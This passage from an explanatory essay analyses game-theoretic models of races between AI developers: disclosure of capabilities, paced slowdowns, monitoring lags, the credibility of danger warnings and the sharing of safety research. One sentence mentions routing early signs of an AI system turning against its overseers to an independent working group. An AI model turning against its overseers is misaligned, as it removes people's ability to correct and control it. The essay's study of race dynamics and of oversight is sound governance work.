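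Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate a race with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. In this race, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When decisiveness is close to 0, all the cases are safe because nobody gains much by taking risks. No information is still at least as safe as private information.

A decisiveness of 6 isn't extreme. At that level, a lead of 0.1, a tenth of what a developer gains by dropping all precautions, gives a 65 percent chance of winning. The figure of 6 applies only to that one combination of μ and enmity, and the paper gives no general formula for the border. That combination lies almost exactly on the border in the original model, whose formulas give a 49.5 percent chance of disaster with either private or public information. So in this example, the harm from disclosure appears above a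 decisiveness of 6 and fades to almost nothing as decisiveness grows without limit.

Under the 2013 formulas, public information is more dangerous in a fully decisive race when μ is above ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*), if enmity (*e*) is at most about 0.6. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the condition with (*e* + 1) cubed instead of squared, which makes the threshold too high.

| | Which is safer, private or public information? |
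|---|---|
| Fully decisive race, high μ | Private |
| Fully decisive race, low μ, enmity below 1 | Public |
| μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9, decisiveness above 6 | Private, by a shrinking margin as decisiveness grows very large |
| μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9, decisiveness below 6 | Public, until both are completely safe |

Nobody has measured the decisiveness of the race between AI developers. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when people are still searching for an approach that works and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer how to build a bomb, and the United States then increased its spending enormously.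 The war had also grown by then, so we can't separate the effect of decisiveness from that of enmity in this example.

By the same standard, scaling up the last model is a more decisive race than looking for a new method. Developers do both, so a developer that wants to know whether disclosure is safe would have to judge how much of its rivals' progress comes from each. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single theoretical model, including their own, in an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work.

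### If the loser can also cause a disaster

In the original model, only the winner's system can fail. But a developer that comes second may keep its system running, and may have run dangerous tests during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average of both developers' precautions, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's.

This makes the race more dangerous in all three information cases. The clearest reason is that each developer benefits less from its own precautions, since the rival's carelessness can cause a disaster anyway. With no information, each side's safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*), unless that level is already at the maximum. If both sides count equally and enmity is 0.9, the factor is 0.55. In the fully decisive race with a μ of 1.44, safety drops from 0.80 to 0.44, raising the chance of disaster from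 20 to 56 percent.

In the model, this problem is partly offset because weak developers become somewhat more careful, since their choices now matter to them even if they lose. But the developers that cut corners are then the moderately strong ones, which are also more likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that policymakers should then pay more attention to capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. Secrecy about capabilities does not address the underlying problem, since a loser's accident harms everyone whether or not the loser knew it was losing.

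### If developers can respond to each other

Both models let each side choose its safety level only once. Real developers choose repeatedly and see some of what their rivals do between choices. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that the 2013 model can't address how firms observe each other and coordinate over time. In their own model, two firms may stop because each can see that the other has stopped, so secrecy has a drawback that one-off models leave out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds internal capabilities that rivals see only after a lag.

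*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how 338 participants reacted to learning that they were behind in a multi-round race, where each unsafe step moved a player forward 1.5 places instead of 1. Players who were behind chose unsafe steps more often than players who were ahead. The strongest predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round.

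The finding about position is less solid than the title suggests. It comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after the data failed to support their planned hypotheses. Among pairs who had both just played safe, being further ahead made an unsafe choice less likely, but the result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment varied only the level of private risk, so it can't show whether hiding players' positions would have led to safer choices.

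It does cast doubt on the idea that a developer relaxes when it finds out it is far behind. In the table above, with a decisiveness of 5, the leader relaxes as the gap grows, and its safety level rises from 0.44 to 0.83, while the safety level of the developer behind it falls from 0.37 to 0.26. At an enmity of 1, the lagging developer gains nothing from the leader's success, so it has reason to gamble on even a small chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models risky technology races between states, finds that a lagging state is more restrained when enmity is moderate or the state isn't very capable. In those cases, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

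### Can rivals believe a capability claim?

Everything so far assumes that the information is true and that everyone knows it is. Cheap talk about capabilities has the same problem as cheap talk about intentions. In the fully decisive model with public information, the leader's expected payoff is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. A leader has a reason to exaggerate, because it does better the further behind its rival believes itself to be. But a developer that expects its rival to respond to bad news by speeding up has a reason to play down its progress. A rival that hears a claim about capabilities therefore may not know which way the speaker is biased, whereas the listener in Crawford and Sobel's model does.

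The missile race of the 1950s shows how an exaggerated claim can backfire. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would hold back if it thought it was far behind, and in 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built its own quickly and, by 1961, had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4.

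Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of private information, in which a country that thinks it is weak takes risks, and they suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. That is possible, because the Soviet Union was in fact behind. But the Americans seem to have reacted as they did because they believed something close to the boast. If the Soviet Union had really had a large lead, announcing it truthfully could have had the same effect, which is a problem for the claim that rivals relax when their capabilities are far apart.

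The Soviet Union proved its capability by launching Sputnik in 1957. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme a low priority. It then hurried to launch a satellite, and did so about four months later. This fits the prediction that rivals will race when they find they are close in capability. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme, built six weapons by 1990 and didn't set off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that its mechanisms are plausible but not how common they are.

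### Benchmark results and release dates

Rivals can test a released model themselves, so publishing its scores reveals little they couldn't find out. Disclosing capabilities matters more for systems that only the developer can use. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view on whether developers would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected developers to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Some also pointed to pressures against secrecy, including leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

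A rival can learn from a benchmark result for an internal model how large the gap is, that a particular capability is possible, and that a known method still works. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on information sharing among government AI safety institutes, warns that leaked evaluation results could lead competitors to research directions they wouldn't otherwise have thought promising. News that a known method still works may make the race look more decisive. In both models, a race that looks more decisive gives developers more reason to cut corners, even if the gap is unchanged.

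But hiding capabilities from rivals also hides them from outsiders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that capability information helps third parties judge how risky internal models are and how fast they are improving. It also acknowledges that rivals may speed up if they learn, for example, that a developer has moved much of its computing power to internal use. For that case, it suggests publishing normalised figures or broad summaries as a compromise. A summary can show overseers that progress is accelerating without letting a competitor work out that it is two points behind on a particular test.

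Deciding case by case also lets rivals learn from a developer's silence. Suppose a developer publishes its results when it has a comfortable lead, which may discourage rivals, and withholds them when the race is close. Rivals that notice the pattern will infer from silence that the race is close. The developer can avoid this only by deciding what it will publish, and when, before it knows the results. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the choice to disclose for future work, so they compare fixed rules under which either everyone's capabilities are known or nobody's are.

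Release dates reveal less about capability, but they give a rival a definite date to beat. Suppose B expects to release a model in seven weeks and learns that A will release one in six. B now knows it can release first by skipping two weeks of testing, whereas without the date it couldn't have known whether two weeks would be enough. If B needs another year, the announcement gives it no reason to skip testing. Announcing a delay can also be risky when the race is close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that postpones a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors, and those competitors can learn from an announcement how much time they have. A developer that wants its delay to make the race safer therefore needs some assurance about how its rivals will use the extra time.

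## Slowing down together, and seeing whether the rival does

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men at the start of *Racing to Ruin*. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they work out when two developers that care only about profit would slow down together without a government forcing them to.

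### A race against a moving threshold

Each developer in the later model chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year of racing adds 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a developer that keeps racing eventually passes the threshold.

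No disaster can happen while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate λ called the *hazard*, which may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the hazard at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

A developer's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, each developer's profits rise at rate α − β when both advance equally.

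The paper concentrates on two patterns of behaviour. In the *racing profile*, both developers always go at full speed. In the *pacing profile*, their speed depends on their positions. When the developers are level, they race below the threshold, advance at speed *g* once they reach it, and pause if they are a little above it. If they are far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety. When one developer is behind, it races to catch up. The leader then does whatever is best for itself, which may be to let its rival catch up, to race a little further before pausing, or never to pause.

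In this model, a close race is the kind in which pacing works, although it was the most dangerous kind in the 2013 model. Developers earn profits continuously and can respond to each other's moves, so a small lead is worth little if the rival reacts at once.

### What pacing and racing are worth

Suppose the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, and both developers start level on it. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β) without any risk. With a discount rate of *r*, this is worth

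1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

times their current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard works like an extra discount rate, because each year of future profit arrives only if no disaster has happened. Racing is therefore worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Let α − β be 0.1, *g* be 0.6 and *r* be 0.15, all per year. Pacing is then worth 1/0.09, or 11.1 years of current profit, at any hazard. Racing is worth 14.3 years of current profit if the hazard is 0.02 and 9.1 if it is 0.06. Pacing and racing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.04.

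Both developers would rather race together than pace together even at a hazard of 0.02, which means an 18 percent chance of disaster within ten years and near certainty if the race goes on long enough. They are indifferent between the two at 0.04, where the ten-year chance is 33 percent.

These figures compare what each developer gets if both pace with what it gets if both race. They don't yet show what either would choose, given what it expects the other to do.

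### Three regions

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives two cutoffs for this. Permanent pacing is possible only if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.04 in the example. At that same hazard, joint pacing and joint racing are worth the same. The two points coincide because a developer can secure at least the value of joint racing on its own. If it races from the threshold, it sets the frontier, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race, and its rival can't be more capable than in a joint race. When joint racing is worth more than pacing, the developer will therefore leave any pact, whatever its rival threatens.

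The other cutoff concerns a developer whose rival always races. Suppose the developer is slightly ahead and on the threshold. If it slows from full speed to *g*, it avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead, but its profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)α. The rival's progress reduces its profits by the same amount either way, so β doesn't affect the comparison. Racing is therefore better when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)α. In the example, if α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, this cutoff is 0.08.

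| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which profiles are equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11.1 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.06 | 11.1 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.10 | 11.1 | 6.7 | Only pacing |

The last row offers only limited reassurance, because the pacing profile allows racing when safety is too far behind. At a hazard of 0.06, two developers who are level with each other would pause if safety needed less than about 1.8 years to catch up, and would otherwise race. At 0.10, they would wait up to 3.9 years. A pact that both would keep if they made it now may therefore no longer hold if they first race for another two or three years.

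Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, they fall to 0.02 and 0.04, and a hazard of 0.06 moves from the middle region into the one where pacing is the only equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing developer. Greater patience favours pacing in that case, because more of the danger lies in the future. With a constant hazard, patience does not affect the cutoffs.

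### Where talk could matter

Talk could matter most in the middle region. This is an inference, because Fudenberg and Koh don't model messages between the developers. Where racing is the only equilibrium, each developer would break a promise to pace. Where pacing is the only equilibrium, racing regardless isn't a best response, even to a rival that races regardless. In between, the developers are in something like the stag hunt.

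In one of the paper's examples, the leader might need little reassurance to slow down. It is on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, and the hazard grows with distance. Racing at once is worth 0.345 times its current annual profit. Slowing until the rival catches up, and then racing because the rival is still racing, is worth 0.340. By the same formulas, slowing is worth 0.370 if the rival also slows once it has caught up. The leader should therefore slow if it thinks the chance of the rival doing so is more than about 17 percent. That percentage would change with other numbers, but here the leader risks little by slowing because it can race again as soon as it sees that its rival hasn't slowed.

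A promise to slow down has the weakness Aumann pointed out, since a developer that intends to race would make it too. The promise is useful because the rival can soon check whether the developer is keeping it.

The developers might also agree on something worse for everyone else. The paper shows that, for part of the middle region, both can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. In the worked example, this applies to hazards from 0.04 up to 0.05. Each developer profits from its own risky turn and then lets the other have one, while outsiders bear the danger in both turns. Two developers who are free to talk about speed could settle on this arrangement instead of the safe one.

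### When the newest models are out of sight

So far, each developer can always see how capable its rival is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers internal models, by assuming a fixed lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities are visible to the rival, earn profits and create risk.

A developer that breaks the pact can then race for *L* years before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that the rival can't close, because neither can go faster than full speed. In the simple repeated game, a cheat's advantage ended once punishment began, but here the cheat keeps its lead throughout the race that follows.

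Take the worked example with a hazard of 0.06. The paper's formula for the value of cheating reduces to 14.3 − 5.2exp(−0.07*L*). If *L* is zero, this is 9.1, the same as joint racing, so cheating gains nothing. It passes 11.1, the value of pacing, when the lag reaches 7.0 years. The same calculation gives these limits for other hazards:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
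| Below 0.04 | Pacing isn't possible |
| 0.045 | 1.4 years |
| 0.05 | 3.0 years |
| 0.06 | 7.0 years |
| 0.07 | 13.7 years |
| 0.08 or more | Any lag |

At 0.08 and above, a developer would rather pace even if its rival couldn't punish it for racing, so it doesn't matter how soon the rival finds out.

How much secrecy a pact can survive depends heavily on how quickly a lead turns into money. The lags in the table are long because the example has profits growing by only about 10 percent a year when both developers race. If α, β, *r* and the hazard are all ten times higher, joint racing raises profits by about 170 percent a year, and every lag is a tenth as long. The 7.0 years become about eight months and the 1.4 years become about seven weeks, so a few months of secrecy may no longer be harmless.

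So a developer may gain from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the company could do this, and name METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The evaluator could report only whether the developer is keeping to the agreed speed.

### If stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin* gives a less favourable account of better monitoring. In that model, a developer that stops can't start again, and its rival hears of the stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the rival keeps improving, which erodes the profits of the developer that stopped, and the danger continues. If news travels slowly enough, neither developer gains by stopping first, so racing forever is an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster.

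If news travels fast enough and some further conditions hold, both developers eventually stop. But each would prefer to stop second, so each waits for confirmation that the other has stopped, and development goes further than it would if stops were visible immediately. Fudenberg and Koh show that the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

In the next version of the model, each developer suspects that its rival will never stop, whatever the risk. If this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is weak, two developers that are both willing to stop will rarely race forever. At intermediate levels, stopping immediately and racing forever can both be equilibria. Somewhat faster detection can then make matters worse, because each developer loses little by waiting for proof that its rival will stop, and neither is willing to stop without it. With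 still faster detection, stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again, because a developer that stops first doesn't have to wait long for its rival to follow.

The trouble arises largely because some steps are hard to reverse. A developer that pauses a training run can resume it, as in the pacing model, so it risks less by going first. One that dismisses its research staff or gives up its data centres is closer to the situation in *Racing to Ruin*. Developers making a pact that requires such steps would have reason to set up fast monitoring before anyone stops.

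### Rivals outside the pact

Both papers model two developers, but there are more than two at the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh note that if stops are permanent and everyone sees them at once, their upper limit on how far development goes holds for any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it and have the same reason to follow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not extend its results beyond two developers. A Lawfare essay argues that a pause must be collective and verifiable to be effective. It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, since none could be confident that the others would.

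A simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) suggests how much it can matter when one competitor doesn't slow down. In it, a leading country adopts a pacing rule while a follower keeps racing. When only the leader's systems are counted, a ceiling on risk lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and a rule that restricts the leader's researchers to older models lowers it to 68 percent. But the follower can then catch up, and the probability that it causes a catastrophe before the leader does rises from 13 percent in the unrestricted race to 47 percent under the ceiling and 36 percent under the older-model rule. The percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the same mechanism would apply to two companies that slowed down together while a third caught up and passed them.

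### Motives other than profit

The developers in the pacing model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about the harm to everyone else. In the worked example, developers that put enough weight on that harm would want to pace at a hazard of 0.02 as well.

A developer may also resist a pact because it believes it is more careful than its competitors. Lawfare describes developers that each believe this and so conclude that they should carry on. The pacing model leaves this belief out, because its hazard depends only on how advanced the leading system is, not on who built it. A developer convinced that it is the safe one would see its rival's lead as a danger in itself. It might then refuse to let the rival catch up, even though the pacing profile often requires the leader to do so.

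### Safety progress that developers choose

The model treats the speed of safety progress, *g*, as fixed from outside, although developers pay for much of that work. A slowdown could raise *g* if they moved staff and computing power from capability research to safety. It could also lower *g* if safety researchers learn most by studying the newest systems. In the example, a fall in *g* from 0.6 to 0.5 would raise the lower cutoff from 0.04 to 0.05, so pacing would no longer be possible at a hazard of 0.045. The terms of a pause therefore matter as well as its length. *Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes a pause in which all computing power goes to customers from one in which the share normally used for research goes to safety.

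Developers can also learn about safety from each other's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but can also make them wait too long. A firm may wait for a rival to deploy first and learn from the result. Rivals might therefore be wrong to read a developer's delay as goodwill or as a sign that it is keeping to a pact.

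### How many competitors, and with how much money

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), each firm chooses how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom" when AGI arrives. Like the 2013 model, this one is static, meaning that each firm chooses only once.

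When more firms share the same resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

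Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk changes at the same critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety, while with many firms they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore do harm in a market with only a few developers, if it left them less to spend on safety while they still competed on speed.

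In the static model, a firm that credibly commits to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too, and all can end up better off. Non-binding messages can't provide that commitment. In the pacing model, developers can slow down together without it, because each sees what the others do and can respond to a breach. Binding commitments and fast monitoring are thus partly substitutes, and a pact with neither depends on trust alone.

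On this account, firms that call for regulation of their whole industry may be acting in their own interest, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Mergers could also relieve that pressure, but having fewer rivals would make tacit price collusion easier to sustain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find some merit in adding a competitor, if it is a publicly supported developer that puts safety before speed. Private developers would then have less reason to hurry, so the risk could fall even with more developers competing.

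## Sharing danger warnings and safety research with a rival

A developer that finds a danger in its own systems often has reason to tell its competitors, because an accident at any one developer could harm them all. But it also gains if a competitor gives up a promising technique or delays a release, so the competitor has to consider whether the developer would have given the same warning if the technique were harmless.

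### Why a true warning may not be believed

Suppose developer A warns B about a training technique that B plans to use. Before the warning, B thought there was a 10 percent chance that the technique was dangerous. If it is dangerous, A always warns. If it is harmless, A still warns with probability *m*, either because it is lying or because its tests gave a false alarm. After hearing the warning, B should put the chance of danger at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9*m*). That is 53 percent if *m* is 0.1, but only 18 percent if *m* is 0.5.

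Now suppose a safety project that removes the danger costs B 1, and the disaster would cost it 4. The project is worthwhile once the chance of danger is above 25 percent, so B acts on the warning only if it thinks *m* is below one third. Even if A has never lied, B will ignore its warning if B suspects A would raise a false alarm half the time.

The companies' own behaviour may add to that suspicion. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that AI labs have warned of extraordinary danger for years while their business kept growing. A could make its warning more believable by offering to pause for as long as B does. A would then gain little from a false warning, since both would lose the same amount of time. The offer is less convincing if A has just released a model and B was about to release one.

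### Two labs with private warning systems

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, models this problem with two competing labs. Each lab has an early warning system whose results only that lab can see. Each decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other.

The paper finds that the labs can fall into a "hysteresis trap", in which they set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to trigger joint action.

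Extending the numbers above shows how this might happen. Suppose both labs see the same evidence, a lab loses a further 2 if it does the safety project and its rival doesn't, and a lab gains 1 if it skips the project while its rival does it. The project is then worthwhile for a lab only if the chance of disaster is at least 75 percent when its rival skips the project, or 50 percent when its rival does it.

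| Chance of disaster | What the labs do |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Neither acts, and neither would gain if both did |
| 25% to 50% | Neither acts, although both would gain if both did |
| 50% to 75% | Both act or neither does, depending on what each expects |
| Above 75% | Both act |

In the third row, each lab will respond to a 60 percent risk only if it is used to seeing the other respond. This dependence on past behavior is called hysteresis. Agreeing in advance on the risk level at which both will act could move the labs from ignoring the risk to responding to it. Such an agreement would not be enough in the second row, where each lab prefers that only its rival stops.

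### Showing only the worst results

The paper's other result is that a lab can undermine trust in the evidence the labs share by disclosing evidence selectively to make a danger look more severe.

A warning is weaker evidence of danger if the sender picked the worst of many test results. Suppose A can run ten tests on a technique, each of which gives an alarming result 50 percent of the time if the technique is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is harmless. B starts out thinking the chance of danger is 20 percent. If A chooses one test in advance and it gives an alarming result, B should raise that estimate to 56 percent. But if A runs all ten and shows B only the worst result, B should raise it only to 28 percent, because ten tests of a harmless technique will produce at least one alarming result 65 percent of the time.

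If five of the ten tests had given alarming results, A could have moved B's estimate to about 98 percent by showing all of them instead of only one.

A well-known argument suggests that this problem should solve itself, but only if B knows which tests A ran. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) attributes the reasoning to the economists Grossman and Milgrom. Buyers assume the worst when a company is silent about its product's quality, so the company has an overriding reason to disclose it. Similarly, B could assume that any test A doesn't mention gave a reassuring result, and A would then want to report every alarm. To make this possible, the labs could tell each other which tests they will run before they run them.

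### Checking the evidence

According to the early-warning paper, a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Suppose A sends its rival B a false warning. A gains *g* if B believes it and loses *k* if B exposes it, which happens with probability *v*. A then expects to lose by lying if *v* is above *g*/(*g* + *k*). This threshold is 75 percent if the gain is three times the loss, and 25 percent if the loss is three times the gain.

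A lab that is close to verifying a danger might soon have found it without the warning. A lab that is far behind would learn more from the warning but may have no system on which to repeat the tests. So warnings may be most believable between closely matched labs, even though they save those labs the least time.

Checking can also give away secrets. An essay on verifying AI agreements in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, raises the question of what else a party discloses when it lets others observe its work. To prove that a technique produces a dangerous ability, A might have to show B how to produce it.

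Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured tiered disclosure, in which developers would share general findings widely but give detailed scenarios and parameters only to trusted technical bodies. Some participants thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending early signs that an AI system is turning against its overseers to an independent working group. If neither lab controls such a group, it could confirm one lab's evidence to the other without passing on the method.

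A developer may also keep quiet because it could be sued or lose customers if it reports a danger before it has a fix. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that without some protection from these consequences, developers may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

### When everyone believes the warning

Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals that can each deploy artificial general intelligence. The leader deploys first, pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system turns out to be safe, which has probability *π*. If it isn't safe, both rivals lose *D*. In the version in which the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

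leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. The difference is *πV* − *I*, so a rival prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/*π*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 10 and *π* is one half. A warning then convinces both rivals that a disaster would be twice as bad as they had thought.

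| Loss from a disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10 | −50 | 40 |
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |

Both rivals are worse off after the warning, but each still prefers leading to following by as much as before. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which rivals deploy even though they expect a net loss from doing so. With these numbers, the region runs from 20 to 120 before the warning and from 20 to 220 after it.

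A warning can even speed up the race if a developer believes that it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 47 percent. Deploying first would then also lower the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points. The smallest prize for which it would deploy falls from 20 to 14 if a disaster means a loss of 100, and to 8 if the loss is 200.

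This argument is about how bad a disaster would be, but a warning can also change *π*, the chance that the system is safe. *π* doesn't cancel out, because a leader whose system fails doesn't get the prize. If a warning lowers *π* from one half to one quarter, the smallest prize worth racing for doubles from 20 to 40. A prize of 100 would still be worth racing for unless *π* fell below 10 percent. But news that a technique probably won't work safely should deter rivals more than news that failure would be terrible.

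The cancellation also depends on the assumption that if one rival doesn't deploy, the other will. If both could hold back and get 0, the leader's payoffs of −10 and −60 would be reasons to hold back, and a worse disaster would be a stronger reason. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their model covers the choice to start racing, whereas his covers a race already under way, in which the rival is expected to accelerate. The disagreement is therefore about whether rivals can still respond to each other's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model they can, and greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain.

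Tan concludes that a limited disaster would change the race only if it led governments or rivals to change the payoffs. One option is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to make a private developer as cautious as someone who counted both rivals' losses. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much if *D* is the loss from global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help. Another option is to share the prize. With the original numbers, the follower would need about 45 percent of it.

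### Does sharing research change who wins?

In this model, shared safety research could help more than a warning. If it raised *π* from 50 to 90 percent for both rivals, the suicide region would shrink from prizes between 20 and 120 to prizes between about 11 and 22. Whether rivals would share such research depends partly on how it affects their chances of winning.

The philosopher Michael Strevens analysed a similar choice for scientists competing to make a discovery. If sharing speeds up every group by the same factor, the discovery comes sooner but each group's chance of making it first stays the same. Suppose group A has a 30 percent chance per year of making the discovery and group B has 20 percent, treated as constant rates. A will be first 60 percent of the time, and the average wait is two years. If sharing doubles both rates, the average wait falls to one year and A is still first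 60 percent of the time.

The argument fails if one side learns more than the other. If sharing doubles B's rate but raises A's by only a tenth, A's chance of being first falls to 45 percent, so A has reason to keep its work secret. B may then do the same. The two could agree to share before they know who will benefit more, but developers tend to have an opinion about who is ahead.

Faster discovery is usually good in science, but faster progress on AI capabilities may leave less time for safety, so some secrecy among developers could be an advantage. Commercial incentives already encourage secrecy, because a developer makes most of its money from the last steps, when it has a product to sell. A scientist, by contrast, may publish an intermediate result because it earns credit straight away.

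Safety research is easier to share if it does little to change who wins. A developer that wants to avoid a disaster then benefits when its rival becomes safer, and it doesn't give up its lead. This gives rivals a reason to agree to share all their safety findings while keeping capability research to themselves. The agreement would be harder to keep whenever a safety finding also made systems more capable, since the developer that shared it could fall behind.

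### Spending safety on speed

Rivals may also use better safety methods to take more risks. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which researchers find a way to make many AI systems safer at little cost and share it with every company and government, but a few years later the systems companies deploy are as dangerous as before. The post introduces a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe of the trade-off between safety and performance, which offers one possible explanation.

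Better safety methods can fail to lower the chance of disaster even when a developer has no rival. Suppose a developer chooses how powerful to make its system, *x*, and the chance of disaster is *x*/*k*, where *k* measures how good the available safety methods are. The system earns *x* if nothing goes wrong, so the developer expects to earn *x*(1 − *x*/*k*). This is largest when *x* is *k*/2, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster whatever *k* is. If a shared breakthrough doubles *k*, the developer doubles *x* and expects to earn twice as much, and the public faces the same chance of disaster from a more powerful system.

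Developers can't always raise performance enough to offset a safety improvement. If *k* rises from 2 to 4, the developer would like to raise *x* from 1 to 2. But if nobody yet knows how to build a system with an *x* above 1.2, the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 30 percent. The web-app post similarly predicts less of this offsetting when companies are already close to the limit of what they can build, although better safety methods might also help researchers push that limit out. Safety research is therefore more likely to lower risk if developers receive it when they have little performance left to gain, or if they also agree on how much risk to accept.

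### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also share technology with a rival in exchange for a concession. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, proposes that a leader share some of its discoveries with a state that is behind if that state stops pursuing the most dangerous kind of technology. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that join it without nuclear weapons promise not to seek them, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

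When being first is very valuable, the trade can work only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. In a simplified example, being first is worth 10, and the laggard has a probability *w* of getting there first, which rises as the gap narrows. Sharing lowers the leader's payoff by 1 and raises the laggard's by 3. If the laggard drops out in return, the leader gains 10*w* and the laggard loses 10*w*. The leader will therefore offer the trade only if *w* is above 10 percent, and the laggard will accept only if *w* is below 30 percent.

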